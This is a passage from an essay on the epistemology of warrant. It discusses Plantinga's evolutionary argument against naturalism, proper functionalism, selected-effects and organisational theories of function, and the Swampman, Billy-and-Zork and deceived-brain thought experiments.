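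Plantinga calls the idea of an exact calculation laughable, but he offers rough figures. He puts the probability that content affects behaviour at 0.3, given naturalism and evolution. If it does, the probability that the creatures' faculties are reliable is 0.9, and if it doesn't, 0.2. The overall probability of reliability is therefore:

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41

The result is sensitive to the first figure, the probability that content affects behaviour. If it rises above about 0.43 and the other two figures stay the same, reliability becomes more likely than not. Plantinga allows that the probabilities may instead be *inscrutable*, meaning that we can't estimate them at all, but he thinks this is just as bad. If you learned that your thermometer came from a factory whose owner hates technology and deliberately makes some of his instruments unreliable, you couldn't say how likely yours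 was to work, but you wouldn't rely on it.

In the same way, Plantinga argues, anyone who accepts naturalism and evolution has a *defeater* for the belief that his faculties are reliable, that is, a reason to give it up. Since all his beliefs come from those faculties, he also has a defeater for every one of those beliefs, including his beliefs in naturalism and evolution. Having scientists check his faculties wouldn't remove the defeater, because he would need those same faculties to read their report.

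Boudry and Vlerick reply that Plantinga treats the content of a belief as an arbitrary label. Suppose someone swaps the labels on the 3 and 4 keys of a calculator. It still calculates correctly because its wiring hasn't changed. A key stands for 3 because of its wiring, whatever its label, so its meaning still matters to what the calculator does. They think beliefs are similar. If a person fears snakebite and her other beliefs are normal, a brain state that doesn't make her back away from a snake can't be the belief that the snake is dangerous.

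Plantinga also has an argument that accepts a fixed link between brain states and contents. A given brain state, he says, will have the same effects on behaviour whether the belief is true or false. Boudry and Vlerick agree about the behaviour, but point out that its *usefulness* may differ. The belief that a mushroom is safe leads a hominid to eat it in either case, but eating it helps him only if the belief is true. This seems to me the decisive point—

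at least against the claim that selection can't distinguish true beliefs from false ones.

Plantinga also calculates that if a creature has 1,000 independent beliefs, each with an even chance of being true, the chance that at least three-quarters of them are true is less than 10⁻⁵⁸. But beliefs from one faculty are not independent. How well an animal sees, for example, affects the accuracy of thousands of its beliefs at once.

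Plantinga notes that many organisms survive without any beliefs. Boudry and Vlerick reply that this is irrelevant to animals that already use beliefs to guide their behaviour, just as the survival of wingless organisms doesn't show that most birds could manage without wings. They also object that he moves too quickly from claims about the unaided mind to claims about science. Scientists use instruments, mathematics and the work of earlier generations to correct their intuitions, and the theory of evolution itself contradicts the intuition that each species has a fixed essence.

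These replies answer much of Plantinga's argument, but they don't solve the problem with the narrowed definition. Boudry and Vlerick accept that evolved faculties may sacrifice accuracy for speed, err towards the less harmful mistake, and mislead people in new environments. They expect selection to produce mostly reliable faculties, but it could still have favoured some unreliable ones.

### Beliefs that selection did not favour

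The narrowed definition also excludes too many beliefs. The ability to do calculus did not help our ancestors have more children, and Plantinga points out that almost nobody needs to prove Gödel's theorems in order to survive and reproduce. If selection did not favour the ability to do calculus or physics, the definition implies that mathematicians and physicists have no warranted beliefs in their own subjects.

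People use general abilities, such as reasoning and language, for both calculus and astrology. A defender could say that selection favoured these abilities, and so account for calculus, but that origin would not separate good beliefs from bad ones.

Papineau argues that people became capable of science without being selected for it. In his account, the ability to form accurate beliefs on many topics first arose as a by-product of two other abilities, understanding other minds and working out means to ends. Psychologists test the first by telling a child that Sally put her sweets in a basket and that her mother moved them to a drawer while she was out, then asking where Sally will look for them. Between the ages of three and four, children begin to answer correctly that she will look in the basket. Anyone who can do this can tell a true belief from a false one, and can want to avoid having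 a false belief like Sally's. People who can also work out means to ends can then look for methods that lead to true beliefs. Papineau's examples include written records, voyages of exploration and double-entry bookkeeping.

He adds that selection may later have favoured the pursuit of truth directly, since it is so useful. If so, the definition oddly implies that the first people to seek the truth deliberately gained no warranted beliefs by doing so, while their distant descendants gained many by reasoning in exactly the same way.

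In one of Papineau's puzzles, a cancer affects 1 per cent of people like you. A test detects every case, but also gives a positive result for 10 per cent of those without the cancer. If you test positive, how likely is it that you have the cancer? People who ignore how rare it is answer around 90 per cent. But of 1,000 people like you, the 10 with the cancer test positive, and so do 99 of the 990 without it, so the right answer is 10 in 109, or about 9 per cent. If the habit of ignoring rarity is an evolved short cut, as Papineau allows, the definition counts the wrong answer as warranted. The right answer comes from a method that people learn at school or from books, so the definition counts it as unwarranted unless the defender goes back to very broad faculties.

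### One domain at a time

Vlerick and Broadbent, who want to test each faculty separately in each domain, think faculties help an animal survive by producing true beliefs, just as a squirrel's tail helps it survive by helping it balance. They therefore think it is a mistake to ask whether minds evolved for truth or for survival. Even a bias can help an animal reach true beliefs. Ignoring how common something is saves effort, and where this rarely causes errors, the animal can use the saved effort to make more judgments and so arrive at more truths.

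Vlerick and Broadbent also consider the argument that because our faculties are reliable about everyday matters, they must be reliable about scientific ones too. They reject it because the two domains are too loosely connected. Friction keeps people who deal only with ordinary objects on the ground from noticing Newton's laws, so success with such objects is little evidence of success in physics.

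Papineau's account does not supply the missing connection. People use the same ability to look for good methods whether the subject is tigers or tumours, but that ability only helps them choose methods. They still have to find out whether a chosen method gives true answers to the questions at hand, and Papineau describes people as working this out for different kinds of problem.

Any such test uses human faculties to assess human faculties. Vlerick and Broadbent think this circularity can be harmless, as long as the faculties could fail the test. The experiments on human reasoning meet this condition, since psychologists used their own reasoning to discover faults in reasoning. This won't persuade someone who, like Plantinga's naturalist, already has a reason to distrust every faculty at once, but it can give further support to someone who starts with some trust in their faculties.

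It is unclear how finely to divide the domains, which is a version of the generality problem. "Mathematics" is probably too broad, because a doctor may be excellent at arithmetic and still wrongly tell a patient with a positive test that she almost certainly has cancer.

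## Adding a function: faculties that are supposed to produce true beliefs

In the predator example, selection favoured Detector B because it kept animals alive, although most of its alarms were false. A definition that requires only that selection favoured a faculty does not specify what selection must have favoured it *for*. Several philosophers therefore add the condition that a warranted belief must come from a faculty that is supposed to produce true beliefs and is working as it should.

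A thing's *function* is what it is supposed to do. A heart regularly pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. A diseased heart that can't pump still has that function, which is why we say something is wrong with it. A function is therefore different from a success rate. Theories that explain warrant by the functions of our faculties are called *proper functionalism*, and the best known is Plantinga's.

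### Plantinga's four conditions

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proper Functionalism*, Plantinga holds that a belief has warrant if and only if it meets roughly these conditions:

- **Proper functioning:** the faculties that produced the belief are working as they should.
- **Aim at truth:** the purpose of those faculties is to produce true beliefs.
- **Good design:** when such faculties work as they should, in the environment they are meant for, the resulting beliefs are very likely to be true.
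- **Suitable environment:** the believer is in an environment of that kind.

Faculties work "as they should" when they follow a *design plan*, which specifies how a thing should respond in each circumstance and for what purpose. The definition does not mention a designer. A doctor who thinks a heart should beat about 70 times a minute assumes such a plan, wherever it came from. Plantinga also argues that only a conscious designer could supply such a plan, but one can accept the four conditions without accepting this claim.

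To see what each condition contributes, we can remove it and look for a bad belief that meets the other three.

Without the requirement that faculties function properly, a hallucination could count as knowledge. An ageing forest ranger believes that the wind is blowing whenever he hears the chimes outside his kitchen. He has become too deaf to hear them, without noticing, and occasionally hallucinates their sound. One day he hallucinates it while the wind happens to be blowing. Human hearing is for finding out what is going on, it is well designed, and a forest is a suitable place to use it, but the ranger's hearing isn't working properly. The requirement partly answers the charge of emptiness, since it can count one of a person's beliefs as warranted and another as unwarranted.

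Proper function alone can't exclude wishful thinking that works as it should, so Plantinga also requires that the faculty be aimed at truth. Boyce and Plantinga point out in *Proper Functionalism* that parts of our design may serve survival, relief from suffering or loyalty instead. Suppose a patient becomes sure she will recover because of a mental mechanism that exists to comfort the sick, and most people with her illness do recover. Her belief is likely to be true and nothing in her is malfunctioning, but the belief lacks warrant because the mechanism isn't aimed at truth. It would have made her just as confident if the illness were usually fatal. Tom's belief about the train fails for the same reason if his wishful thinking exists to cheer him up. Requiring an aim at truth is the main answer to the charge of emptiness. It also answers part of the charge of falsity, because it excludes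 faculties that selection favoured for something other than truth.

The condition of good design excludes faculties that are meant to produce true beliefs but often fail to. Boyce and Plantinga imagine a well-meaning but incompetent angel who designs a race of thinkers. Their minds work as the angel planned, but most of their beliefs are absurdly false, and any true ones are true by luck.

The environmental condition deals with faculties that work properly but are in the wrong environment. If Stich's toad has beliefs, its belief that a rolling airgun pellet is food comes from a faculty that is working perfectly and serves it well among beetles. Both of these conditions answer the objection about false beliefs.

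The charge of emptiness still partly applies, because the conditions don't specify how broad a faculty is. Plantinga requires the relevant *module* of the design plan to be reliable. A judgment made at dusk may meet this requirement if the plan has one module for all seeing, but fail it if there is a separate module for poor light. There may be a fact about where one module ends and another begins, but it would probably be no easier to discover than the algorithms in Lyons's theory.

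Ruth's lucky belief from the frozen app also meets the four conditions. Her faculties are working, and the Earth is the environment they are meant for. Plantinga came to accept that such cases refute his first version. In his example, he parks his Chevrolet van in the football coach's space, and the coach's staff tow it away and destroy it. Unknown to him, he has just won another Chevrolet van in a competition. His belief that he owns a Chevrolet van is therefore true only by luck.

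He therefore added that the believer's immediate surroundings must not be misleading. This condition has proved hard to define. One attempt ruled out any undetected fact that would make the belief improbable. But suppose you see Paul across the street while his uncle, in London, lies to a friend that Paul's identical twin is visiting him. The uncle's statement makes it less probable that you are seeing Paul, yet you still know that you are. Boyce and Plantinga now suggest that the surroundings must not falsify any assumption the faculty relies on, such as that the clock on the wall is running. They expect someone to find a counterexample to this too, but say that no rival theory has solved the problem either.

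### A brain lesion that gets something right

Goldman's theory already requires a good record of truth, so Plantinga needs an argument that function matters as well. He uses the case of Sam, whose brain lesion causes several processes in his mind. Most of them give him wildly false beliefs, but one makes him believe that he has a brain lesion. He has no evidence for this, and he attributes his strange beliefs to an original turn of mind. The process that makes him believe in the lesion can never go wrong, because it occurs only in people who have the lesion. It is therefore perfectly reliable, but Sam surely doesn't *know* that he has a lesion. According to Plantinga, this is because the process isn't part of how Sam's mind is supposed to work, so its success is an accident.

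A reliabilist could question the perfect score, because it depends on giving the process behind this one belief a type of its own. If the type is "forming beliefs because of the lesion", most beliefs of that type are false, so Sam's belief is not reliably formed. By Lyons's test, the answer depends on whether the algorithm behind this belief also produces the false ones. Boyce and Plantinga avoid this reply by describing the process as separate, as they may in an imaginary case.

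Goldman's extra condition about other available processes might also help. However, Boyce and Plantinga suggest a version in which Sam has plenty of evidence that he has no lesion, but the lesion prevents him from taking that evidence into account.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Greco replies that the problem is the process being too poorly integrated with the rest of Sam's mind to count as one of his abilities, rather than ill health. Greco also takes examples from the neurologist Oliver Sacks of disorders that seem to *produce* knowledge. When a box of matches fell on the floor, a pair of autistic twins could just see that there were 111 of them. A man whose illness gave him unusually vivid memories of childhood painted his home town so accurately that people came to treat him as an expert on its layout, decades after he had last been there.

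If these people have knowledge through malfunction, proper functioning isn't necessary for warrant. Plantinga replies that the twins, who could also pick out large prime numbers, lacked the concept of multiplication, so they may not have had beliefs about primes. This reply doesn't address the matches or the painter. He also suggests that his theory may allow the twins to have knowledge, though presumably only if the faculty responsible was working properly, whatever else was wrong.

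Bardon (2007), in *Reliabilism, proper function, and serendipitous malfunction*, argues that no theory like Plantinga's can improve on a well-constructed reliabilism, because such theories either fail on cases that reliabilism handles or do no better on the cases that are difficult for it. The painter case supports his view, but the case of Sam's lesion counts against it unless a reliabilist can find a principled reason to deny that the process behind Sam's belief is a type of its own.

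### Functions without a designer

Plantinga thinks a design plan needs a designer. The philosopher Ruth Millikan and others argue that natural selection can supply functions by itself. Suppose that brown and green beetles live on brown trees, where birds easily spot and eat the green ones. After many generations all the beetles are brown, *because* being brown hid their ancestors. Camouflage is then a *selected effect* of the colour, and on this theory a trait's selected effects are its functions. Graham (2023), in *Proper Functionalism and the Organizational Theory of Functions*, gives a simple formula, which in slightly plainer words is:

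*A present trait t, of type T, has the function of doing F if and only if:*

1. *ancestors of t did F; and*
2. *selection favoured T because those ancestors did F, so that t exists now partly for that reason.*

Past hearts both thumped and pumped, but only the pumping helped their owners, so thumping is not a function of the heart. A malformed heart that has never pumped still has the function of pumping, because it exists partly as a result of earlier hearts' pumping.

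The same history also supplies the other standards that Plantinga takes from a design plan. A trait is *functioning normally* when it works as it did while selection was favouring it, and *normal conditions* are circumstances like those it worked in then. "Normal" here doesn't mean usual. As Graham reports, Millikan conjectured in 1984 that a true belief is knowledge only if it is true because a process with the function of forming true beliefs functioned normally in normal conditions.

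Graham adds a distinction between having the function of producing an effect and having the function of producing it reliably. Selection can favour a trait for an effect it rarely produces. The function of sperm is to fertilize eggs, though perhaps only one in a billion does. A heart has to pump all the time, and selection favoured hearts that pumped reliably over hearts that did not, so Graham says that the heart's function is to pump blood *reliably*. Likewise, one belief-forming process may have the function of producing true beliefs, and another the function of producing them reliably. He thinks only a process of the second kind can give a belief what he calls "warrant". This is roughly what this report calls justification, since a false belief can have it.

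Detector B shows why this is needed. Its correct alarms saved its owners' ancestors, so it could have the function of producing true beliefs about predators, even though most of its alarms were false in the conditions in which it evolved. On the weaker reading of "function", an animal that heeded an alarm would have a belief from a faculty with this function that was working normally in normal conditions, but the belief would probably be false.

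### The deceived brain

In *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40*, Graham credits Stewart Cohen with the case of the deceived people whose beliefs seem no less justified than ours. The case is an objection to *simple reliabilism*, which measures reliability in the believer's own world. In Graham's version, Norma is walking round a park and forms true beliefs about what she sees. Vicki's experiences are exactly like Norma's, but she is floating in a vat of nutrients while a computer feeds false signals to her senses. She can't detect the deception. Simple reliabilism implies that her beliefs about her surroundings are unjustified, since nearly all of them are false.

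Some reliabilists accept this result. Lyons, for example, grants that Vicki is *rational* but denies that her beliefs are justified, because they have no chance of being true.

Goldman's idea is to judge every imaginary case by what is reliable in the actual world. Vision is reliable here, so Vicki's beliefs count as justified. But the idea gives the wrong answer in another of Cohen's examples, in which the inhabitants of a distant world detect "clairvoyance waves" much as we detect light, and so learn about their surroundings. Their clairvoyance would be useless here, but that is no reason to call their beliefs unjustified. It seems a faculty should be judged by its reliability in the circumstances to which it is suited.

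Michael Bergmann's answer takes Plantinga's conditions, drops the requirement of a suitable environment, and calls what is left justification, provided the believer doesn't think she has a reason to give the belief up. If Vicki is an ordinary human being who has ended up in a vat, her faculties work properly, aim at truth and would be reliable in the environment they are meant for. Her beliefs are therefore justified but not warranted. That seems right, and it fits the ordinary view that someone can hold a belief properly and still fail to know.

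Bergmann's theory also has an awkward result in a case from Todd Long. Long imagines another deceived victim, whose mind is just like Vicki's but whose design plan calls for different responses. The theory implies that this second victim's beliefs are unjustified, though she has the same experiences as Vicki and responds to them in the same way. Bergmann replies that a response strikes us as fitting only to the extent that we already think of it as proper functioning.

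Chris Tucker objects that a good design plan could include absurd rules, such as one that makes a teacher believe Gödel's incompleteness theorem because he believes that his students hate a certain beer. The theorem is necessarily true, so the rule never leads to error, but the students' taste in beer is no reason to believe it. A defender might reply that sensations and beliefs are also connected in ways that look arbitrary from outside. The feeling of pressure in a fingertip doesn't resemble the hardness of a table, yet it justifies the belief that the table is hard. This comparison makes Tucker's example less strange, but the students' taste in beer is still not a good reason to believe the theorem.

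Graham agrees that Vicki's beliefs are justified and wants to know why. A common explanation is that her faculties *would* be reliable in normal conditions. He finds this inadequate, because that doesn't explain why her beliefs are justified in the conditions she is actually in. He compares it to the Scottish banknotes in his wallet, which would buy coffee in Glasgow but not in a New Jersey café.

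His own explanation relies on how selection determines normal functioning. If selection favoured human vision because it reliably produced true beliefs, then normal functioning for vision just *is* working in the way that reliably produced them. So even in the vat, Vicki's vision meets a standard defined in terms of getting things right. In *Warrant, functions, history*, Graham compares her vision to a heart that a surgeon has removed from a patient and put in a dish, where electrical wires make it beat. The heart is beating as it should, though it pumps no blood.

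This shows that Vicki's faculties meet a standard connected with truth, but not that her beliefs are justified. Lyons could agree that her vision is in perfect order and still deny that it leads to true beliefs in the vat, just as the heart in the dish isn't keeping anyone alive.

### Is success guaranteed by definition?

Graham's explanation depends on the strong claim that a faculty with a selected function will fulfil that function often enough when it functions normally in normal conditions. He says this is "a priori necessary", meaning that we can know it without observation. His reasoning is that a faculty has the function of doing F only if its ancestors did F and selection favoured them for it. "Normal functioning" refers to how those ancestors worked when they did F, and "normal conditions" refers to where they did it. If they had never done F, the faculty would not have that function.

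Conscious design does not guarantee any success. Plantinga describes a refrigerator that its maker means to keep at 33°F but designs so badly that its temperature varies between 70°F and 85°F. The refrigerator works as designed but never does its job. Plantinga therefore has to require good design as a separate condition when a function comes from a designer, whereas on the selection account, having a function already requires some degree of success.

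That degree may be very small, as it is for sperm. The guarantee covers *reliable* success only if reliability is part of the function, and outperforming rivals is not enough to establish that. Suppose one detector is right 40 per cent of the time and its rival 30 per cent, and selection favours the first because it is right more often. Its accuracy explains why it spread, but it is still usually wrong. Graham assigns a function of reliable success only where the history involved a high proportion of successes, so he needs evidence of that proportion as well as evidence of selection.

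On Graham's account, a faculty has the right function only if it was reliable. This may seem to make reliability true by definition and bring back the charge of emptiness. Graham answers that it is a contingent fact *which* faculties have the function. Every widow has been married, by definition, but we can't learn from that definition who is a widow. Likewise, we can't work out from Graham's formula whether human vision has the function of reliably producing true beliefs. Graham thinks it does, with some qualifications, and that we know this. But following the philosopher Tyler Burge, he allows that a rabbit's sense of danger may be mostly wrong even in normal conditions, because a rabbit is safer if it runs too often. Beliefs from that faculty would not have even the lesser standing that he calls warrant.

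Requiring this function answers the complaint that the definition excludes nothing, but the definition no longer depends on origin alone. To find out whether a faculty has the function, we have to find out whether it reliably produced true beliefs and spread for that reason. The definition still refers to the faculty's past, but now to its record of producing true beliefs.

The definition does help with the gambler who thinks heads is due after five tails. Suppose that this habit evolved because runs of good or bad luck in finding food tended to end, and that it reliably gave people true beliefs about food. In a casino, the habit would be functioning normally in the wrong environment, so the gambler's belief would be justified on Bergmann's theory but not warranted on Plantinga's. If selection instead favoured the habit because it kept hungry people hopeful, the belief would be neither justified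 nor warranted. To decide whether the belief is justified, we therefore need to know why the habit evolved, not only that it did.

### The dictator who breeds for damaged vision

Plantinga offers a counterexample to the idea that selection can supply functions. A Hitler-like dictator orders his scientists to introduce a mutation into some of the people he persecutes. Those born with it see little but a uniform green, and opening their eyes causes severe pain. The dictator's followers kill members of the group without the mutation before they can have children. After many generations, the damaged vision has spread because people who had it were spared. The selected-effects theory seems to imply that this vision is now working properly, and that a doctor who tried to repair it would be interfering with its function. Plantinga thinks this is plainly wrong.

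Graham, in *Intelligent Design and Selective History*, first objects that people in such pain would be unlikely to go on having children, so the mutation would probably die out. His second objection, which doesn't depend on the first, is that Plantinga's own theory has the same consequence. Plantinga says that a refrigerator acquires a new design plan if its owner reverses a circuit to turn it into a food warmer. It then works badly by the old plan and properly by the new one. The dictator's scientists have redesigned their victims' eyes in the same way, so on Plantinga's view the eyes function properly by the new plan.

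Graham then removes the designer. In his version, a burst of radiation causes the mutation, and the killers spare the affected children because they enjoy watching them suffer. In the first generation, the theory agrees with common sense. The children's eyes are malfunctioning, because they inherited the function of seeing from a long line of eyes that saw. The eyes acquire a new function, keeping the killers away, only after generations of selection. Graham finds this acceptable, since functions change in nature too. The eyes of some cave fish are no longer for seeing, and feathers, which first regulated temperature, came to be for flight as well.

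Even if Graham is wrong about the eyes, the case is a weak objection to the selection account of *warrant*. The victims' eyes acquire the function of deterring killers, which has nothing to do with truth. The account therefore implies that the few beliefs the victims form by sight are unwarranted, which is the correct result.

A variation is more troublesome. Suppose that in the fiftieth generation a girl is born with a chance mutation that restores ordinary sight. She sees a guard at the gate and believes that he is there. Nobody designed her eyes to see. Graham also accepts that a trait loses its old function if selection has not favoured it for that effect in the recent past, so she can't have inherited the function of seeing from her distant ancestors. The formula implies that her eyes are malfunctioning, because they fail to keep the killers away, and that her belief about the guard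 is unwarranted, even though she sees him as clearly as anyone could.

Graham also counts learning and the body's maintenance of its own organs as sources of function, so he can reply that her eyes could have acquired the function of seeing while she was still an infant. But then the function need not come from selection over generations, and the history it requires may be only as long as her own life.

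## Whether the right history is needed at all: the Swampman dispute

The girl born with ordinary sight among people bred for damaged vision has ancestors and an infancy in which her eyes might have acquired the function of seeing, but Swampman, a more famous case, has neither.

Donald Davidson proposed a thought experiment in 1987 in which he is standing beside a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree and destroys him. By chance, the same bolt rearranges the tree's molecules into an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, whom philosophers call *Swampman*, walks out of the swamp and behaves just as Davidson would have. Swampman has no designer and no evolutionary history.

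Davidson used the Swampman story to argue that the duplicate would have no thoughts. In 1993 Ernest Sosa turned it against Plantinga's theory of warrant. *In Defense of Proper Functionalism* (Boyce and Moon 2016) reports that Sosa thought Swampman could have warranted beliefs "not long after creation if not right away". The gambler's fallacy suggests that a good origin isn't enough for warrant, and if Sosa is right, it isn't necessary either.

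The objection also works with accidental origins other than lightning. James Taylor had already described Theodore, who came into being as an unintended side effect of someone's action and who sees, remembers and reasons like anyone else. BonJour imagined Frank, whose ordinary human faculties arose by chance. Frank gets an education, takes an intellectually demanding job and makes what look like contributions to human knowledge. If his origin kept him from knowing things, his colleagues could learn things from his work that he did not know himself, which would be strange.

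### A dilemma about design

Taylor thought Swampman cases left proper functionalists with two bad options. They can deny that the duplicate has warranted beliefs, but that conflicts with a strong intuition. Or they can grant that he has them and loosen the notion of a design plan until he has one too. But if every being with faculties as reliable as ours automatically has a design plan, we could drop the plan from the theory and keep the reliability. Tolly (2021) defends Taylor's argument against later replies in *Swampman*.

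Bergmann thinks our intuitions about Swampman support proper functionalism whether or not we judge his beliefs justified. Swampman's heart and lungs seem healthy and his DNA is human, so it is natural to think that his mind is working properly too. Bergmann claims that we credit him with justified beliefs only to the extent that we think this. Boyce and Moon also defend proper functionalism, but they don't find this true of their own reactions. They suggest that if you convince yourself that no part of Swampman has a function, and then picture him holding conversations and writing philosophy papers, he will still seem to know things.

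One could also say that functions need no history, though Boyce and Moon (2023), in *An Explanationist Defense of Proper Functionalism*, concede that this would leave little difference between proper functionalism and reliabilism. *The dilemma of ahistorical teleosemantics* makes a related argument about theories that explain the content of thoughts by functions that don't depend on history. Such theories rely on what an organism is disposed to do. If its actual body and surroundings determine these dispositions, an organism in bad circumstances has no contentful thoughts. If favourable conditions determine them, we need to appeal to design or selection to specify those conditions, which makes the theory depend on history again.

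According to *Plantinga, Sosa, and the Swampman*, Plantinga answered Sosa that such a duplicate may be impossible and that we would ascribe functions to him anyway. In *Why We Need Proper Function*, Plantinga (1993) also argues that reliability can't replace proper function. Feldman had suggested that a reliabilist could nearly match Plantinga's theory by treating all processes under one module of the design plan as a single type. Suppose that vision is such a module and is generally reliable, and that Plantinga, after too much vodka, sees pink rats crawling over his bed and believes they are there. Feldman's version of reliabilism implies that this belief is warranted because it comes from vision, while Plantinga's theory implies that it isn't, because the vodka made his vision malfunction.

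The rat case refutes that version of reliabilism but not Lyons's. Heavy drinking surely changes some of the parameters Lyons uses, so drunken vision is a separate and much less reliable type of process. We can therefore reject the belief in the rats without asking what vision is for. The brain lesion is a harder case, but Tolly thinks a more demanding reliability condition can handle it. He points to theories on which a process must be reliable under more than one description, and the process that produces Sam's belief that he has a lesion would be unreliable under the broader description.

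### Billy and Zork

In their first paper, Boyce and Moon ask why Swampman seems to know things. They think we rely on the principle that if one person's belief is warranted, and someone else forms the same belief in the same way and in relevantly similar surroundings, then the second person's belief is warranted too. Swampman forms his beliefs as we do, in similar surroundings, so we infer that his are warranted if ours are. Boyce and Moon argue that the principle is false.

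Boyce and Moon's counterexample starts from research on infants. Four-month-olds can predict when a moving object will reappear from behind a screen, and some six-month-olds reach for objects they can't see. Boyce and Moon take this to show that infants know, without having learned it, that hidden objects still exist. The same inborn response would produce many false beliefs in a place where things regularly vanished when nobody was looking.

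Billy is a human infant with a genetic defect. When a red ball rolls behind a screen, he believes it has ceased to exist, though he responds normally to balls of other colours. Suppose experimenters install a hidden laser that destroys every red ball as soon as it leaves his sight. Billy's belief is now true, and such beliefs are reliably true in the laboratory, but he still doesn't seem to *know* that the ball is gone.

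In one thought experiment, Zork is an alien child who is physically almost indistinguishable from a human child. On his planet, red spheres often pop into existence and vanish when an observer looks away. His species has an inborn tendency to believe that a red sphere is gone once it is hidden. If human infants know that a hidden ball still exists, Zork can surely know that a hidden sphere no longer exists.

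Aliens then abduct Billy, and he and Zork watch the same sphere pass behind a screen on Zork's planet. Both conclude that it has ceased to exist, and the physical processes in the children's brains are stipulated to be the same. Boyce and Moon say that Zork knows the sphere is gone but Billy doesn't, which contradicts the principle. The only remaining difference is that the response is normal for Zork's species and a defect in Billy.

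Boyce and Moon also use the case against Sosa's own theory, on which a true belief is knowledge if it manifests a competence at reaching the truth, as a bull's-eye can manifest an archer's skill. If both children have the competence, the theory wrongly implies that Billy knows. If only Zork has it, competence seems to depend on proper function or on species, and Sosa's theory becomes a version of the theory he was attacking.

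Tolly objects that the story leaves out how long Billy will stay in the laboratory on Earth. If he leaves in a week, he will soon form false beliefs about red balls everywhere, and this unreliability would explain why he lacks knowledge. If the experimenters will keep him there for life and destroy every red ball he loses sight of, it is much less clear that he lacks knowledge. Reliability across all the situations that could easily arise may therefore explain our verdicts without any appeal to function.

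Boyce and Moon answer in a later chapter with the example of Sally, a normal infant at home. In a week the same experimenters will abduct her and, for the rest of her life, destroy the red things she loses sight of. Today she sees a red ball roll behind the couch and believes that it is still there. She surely knows this, yet her tendency to form such beliefs is about to become as unreliable as Billy's would be if he left the laboratory. So unreliability a week from now can't explain why Billy lacks knowledge.

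That seems a good answer to Tolly, but Billy's case still differs from Swampman's. Billy has a faculty that is supposed to respond differently and fails to. Swampman's faculties, if they have no functions, aren't supposed to do anything and so can't fail. Billy's case may therefore show that malfunction destroys warrant without showing that a being with no functions lacks it. A defender of Swampman could adopt a narrower principle, that beliefs formed in the same way in similar surroundings share their warrant *unless one of them results from a malfunction*. This principle agrees with Boyce and Moon's verdict on Billy and still implies that Swampman knows things. It also implies that a faculty's history could take warrant away but would not be needed to confer it.

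### Accidents that keep working

Unlike the first paper, the later chapter argues directly that Swampman lacks warrant. It starts with coincidence. If two friends run into each other at a market, their meeting is a coincidence even if each had a good reason to be there, but not if they had arranged it. Boyce and Moon think that knowledge similarly requires the right kind of explanation of why a way of forming beliefs led to the truth. On their view, a belief is warranted only if some of the faculties that produced or sustained it are aimed at truth and reached it *because* they were working properly according to a good design plan.

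The theory requires only some of the faculties to work properly, so it can allow knowledge that depends on a malfunction. Tolly imagined Liz, who takes some hard knocks to the eye sockets and can afterwards distinguish twice as many shades of colour as anyone else. Boyce and Moon distinguish two versions of the case. In the first, her eyes let in more information and her brain adapts to it, as a healthy brain should. They accept that she then knows which shades she is seeing. In the second, the knocks also rearrange the visual centres of her brain at random, and the new arrangement gives her accurate experiences only by luck. They deny that she knows in this version, though she is just as reliable.

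Boyce and Moon support this verdict with an example about a clock. As a prank, Gloria's sister spins its hands wildly and hangs it back on the wall without checking it. By luck, it shows the right time and keeps running. If Gloria looks at it immediately, she correctly believes that it is almost noon, but she doesn't know it. Boyce and Moon think she also lacks knowledge if she first looks three hours later, even though by then the clock could not easily mislead her. They argue that Swampman is in the same position. His faculties may be reliable, but only by accident, and the passing of a few hours doesn't change that.

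The comparison is doubtful because Gloria falsely assumes that the clock is still set as it was before, while Swampman need not assume anything about where his eyes came from to see a ball. The comparison also becomes less persuasive over longer periods. If Gloria used the clock every day for a year and often checked it against the radio, she would surely come to know the time from it, even though its hands had landed in the right place by chance.

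Another difficulty is that evolved faculties owe much to chance mutations. Boyce and Moon can treat many of these mutations like the first version of Liz, with the rest of the animal's brain adapting as it should. But suppose a single mutation alters both eye and brain, and the animal sees better as a result. Their theory seems to imply that the animal knows nothing through its new kind of vision, while its distant descendants, who see in the same way, know a great deal.

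Boyce and Moon have a better case for requiring a particular kind of explanation of why a belief is true. Micha sees what looks like a vase on a pedestal. He is looking at a hologram, but the pedestal projects an image of whatever is hidden inside it, and it contains a real vase. His belief that there is a vase in front of him is therefore true, and not by coincidence. Yet he doesn't know it, because he is right thanks to the device rather than to the way his faculties are meant to work. This shows that not every explanation of why a belief is true is enough for knowledge, but the problem lies in Micha's surroundings, and Swampman's may be ordinary.

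### Functions acquired within one life

Graham thinks that Swampman may well come to have warranted beliefs, but that his faculties will have functions by then. He draws on two theories in which functions can arise from a much shorter history than natural selection requires.

The first is Justin Garson's *generalised selected-effects theory*. Besides effects that helped a trait's earlier copies to reproduce, Garson counts as functions those effects that explain why a trait *persisted* when its rivals did not. Neurons don't have offspring, but the brain keeps some and prunes others because of what they do. Trial-and-error learning works similarly. If someone tries several methods of judging distance and keeps the one that works, that method acquires a function within a single life.

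The other is the *organisational theory*, which Graham has come to prefer. It doesn't require competition between variants. On this theory, a trait has the function of doing F if it did F in the past, this helped to maintain the organism, and the trait persists partly as a result. For example, a heart pumps blood, which helps to keep the animal alive, and the living animal maintains its heart. Swampman's heart would have no function when he first appeared, but it would acquire one once this cycle had repeated often enough that it was no longer an accident.

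Feedback alone doesn't give a trait a function. In an earlier paper, Graham discusses clay crystals that build dams in streams. The dams collect sediment, which forms more crystals of the same kind, so the crystals exist partly because they build dams. But they aren't *supposed* to build dams. Graham therefore adds that the effect must benefit the system that contains the trait. The crystals don't meet this requirement because a dam has no good of its own.

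Graham also denies that Swampman starts with the same warrant as Davidson. Davidson remembers his own childhood, but Swampman's apparent memories of a childhood are false. Some of Swampman's other beliefs are true, but he never had the experiences or conversations from which Davidson got them. He hasn't reasoned his way to any conclusions either. Even if he seems to see a red ball at the moment he appears, no light from a ball has yet entered his eyes. All these beliefs lack warrant in Graham's weaker sense, and on his account a belief without it can't be knowledge.

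These cases are convincing, but they don't favour proper functionalism, because they concern the history of a *belief*, not of the *faculty* that produced it. Goldman's theory gives the same results, since a belief that lightning put into someone's head has no history of reliable operations.

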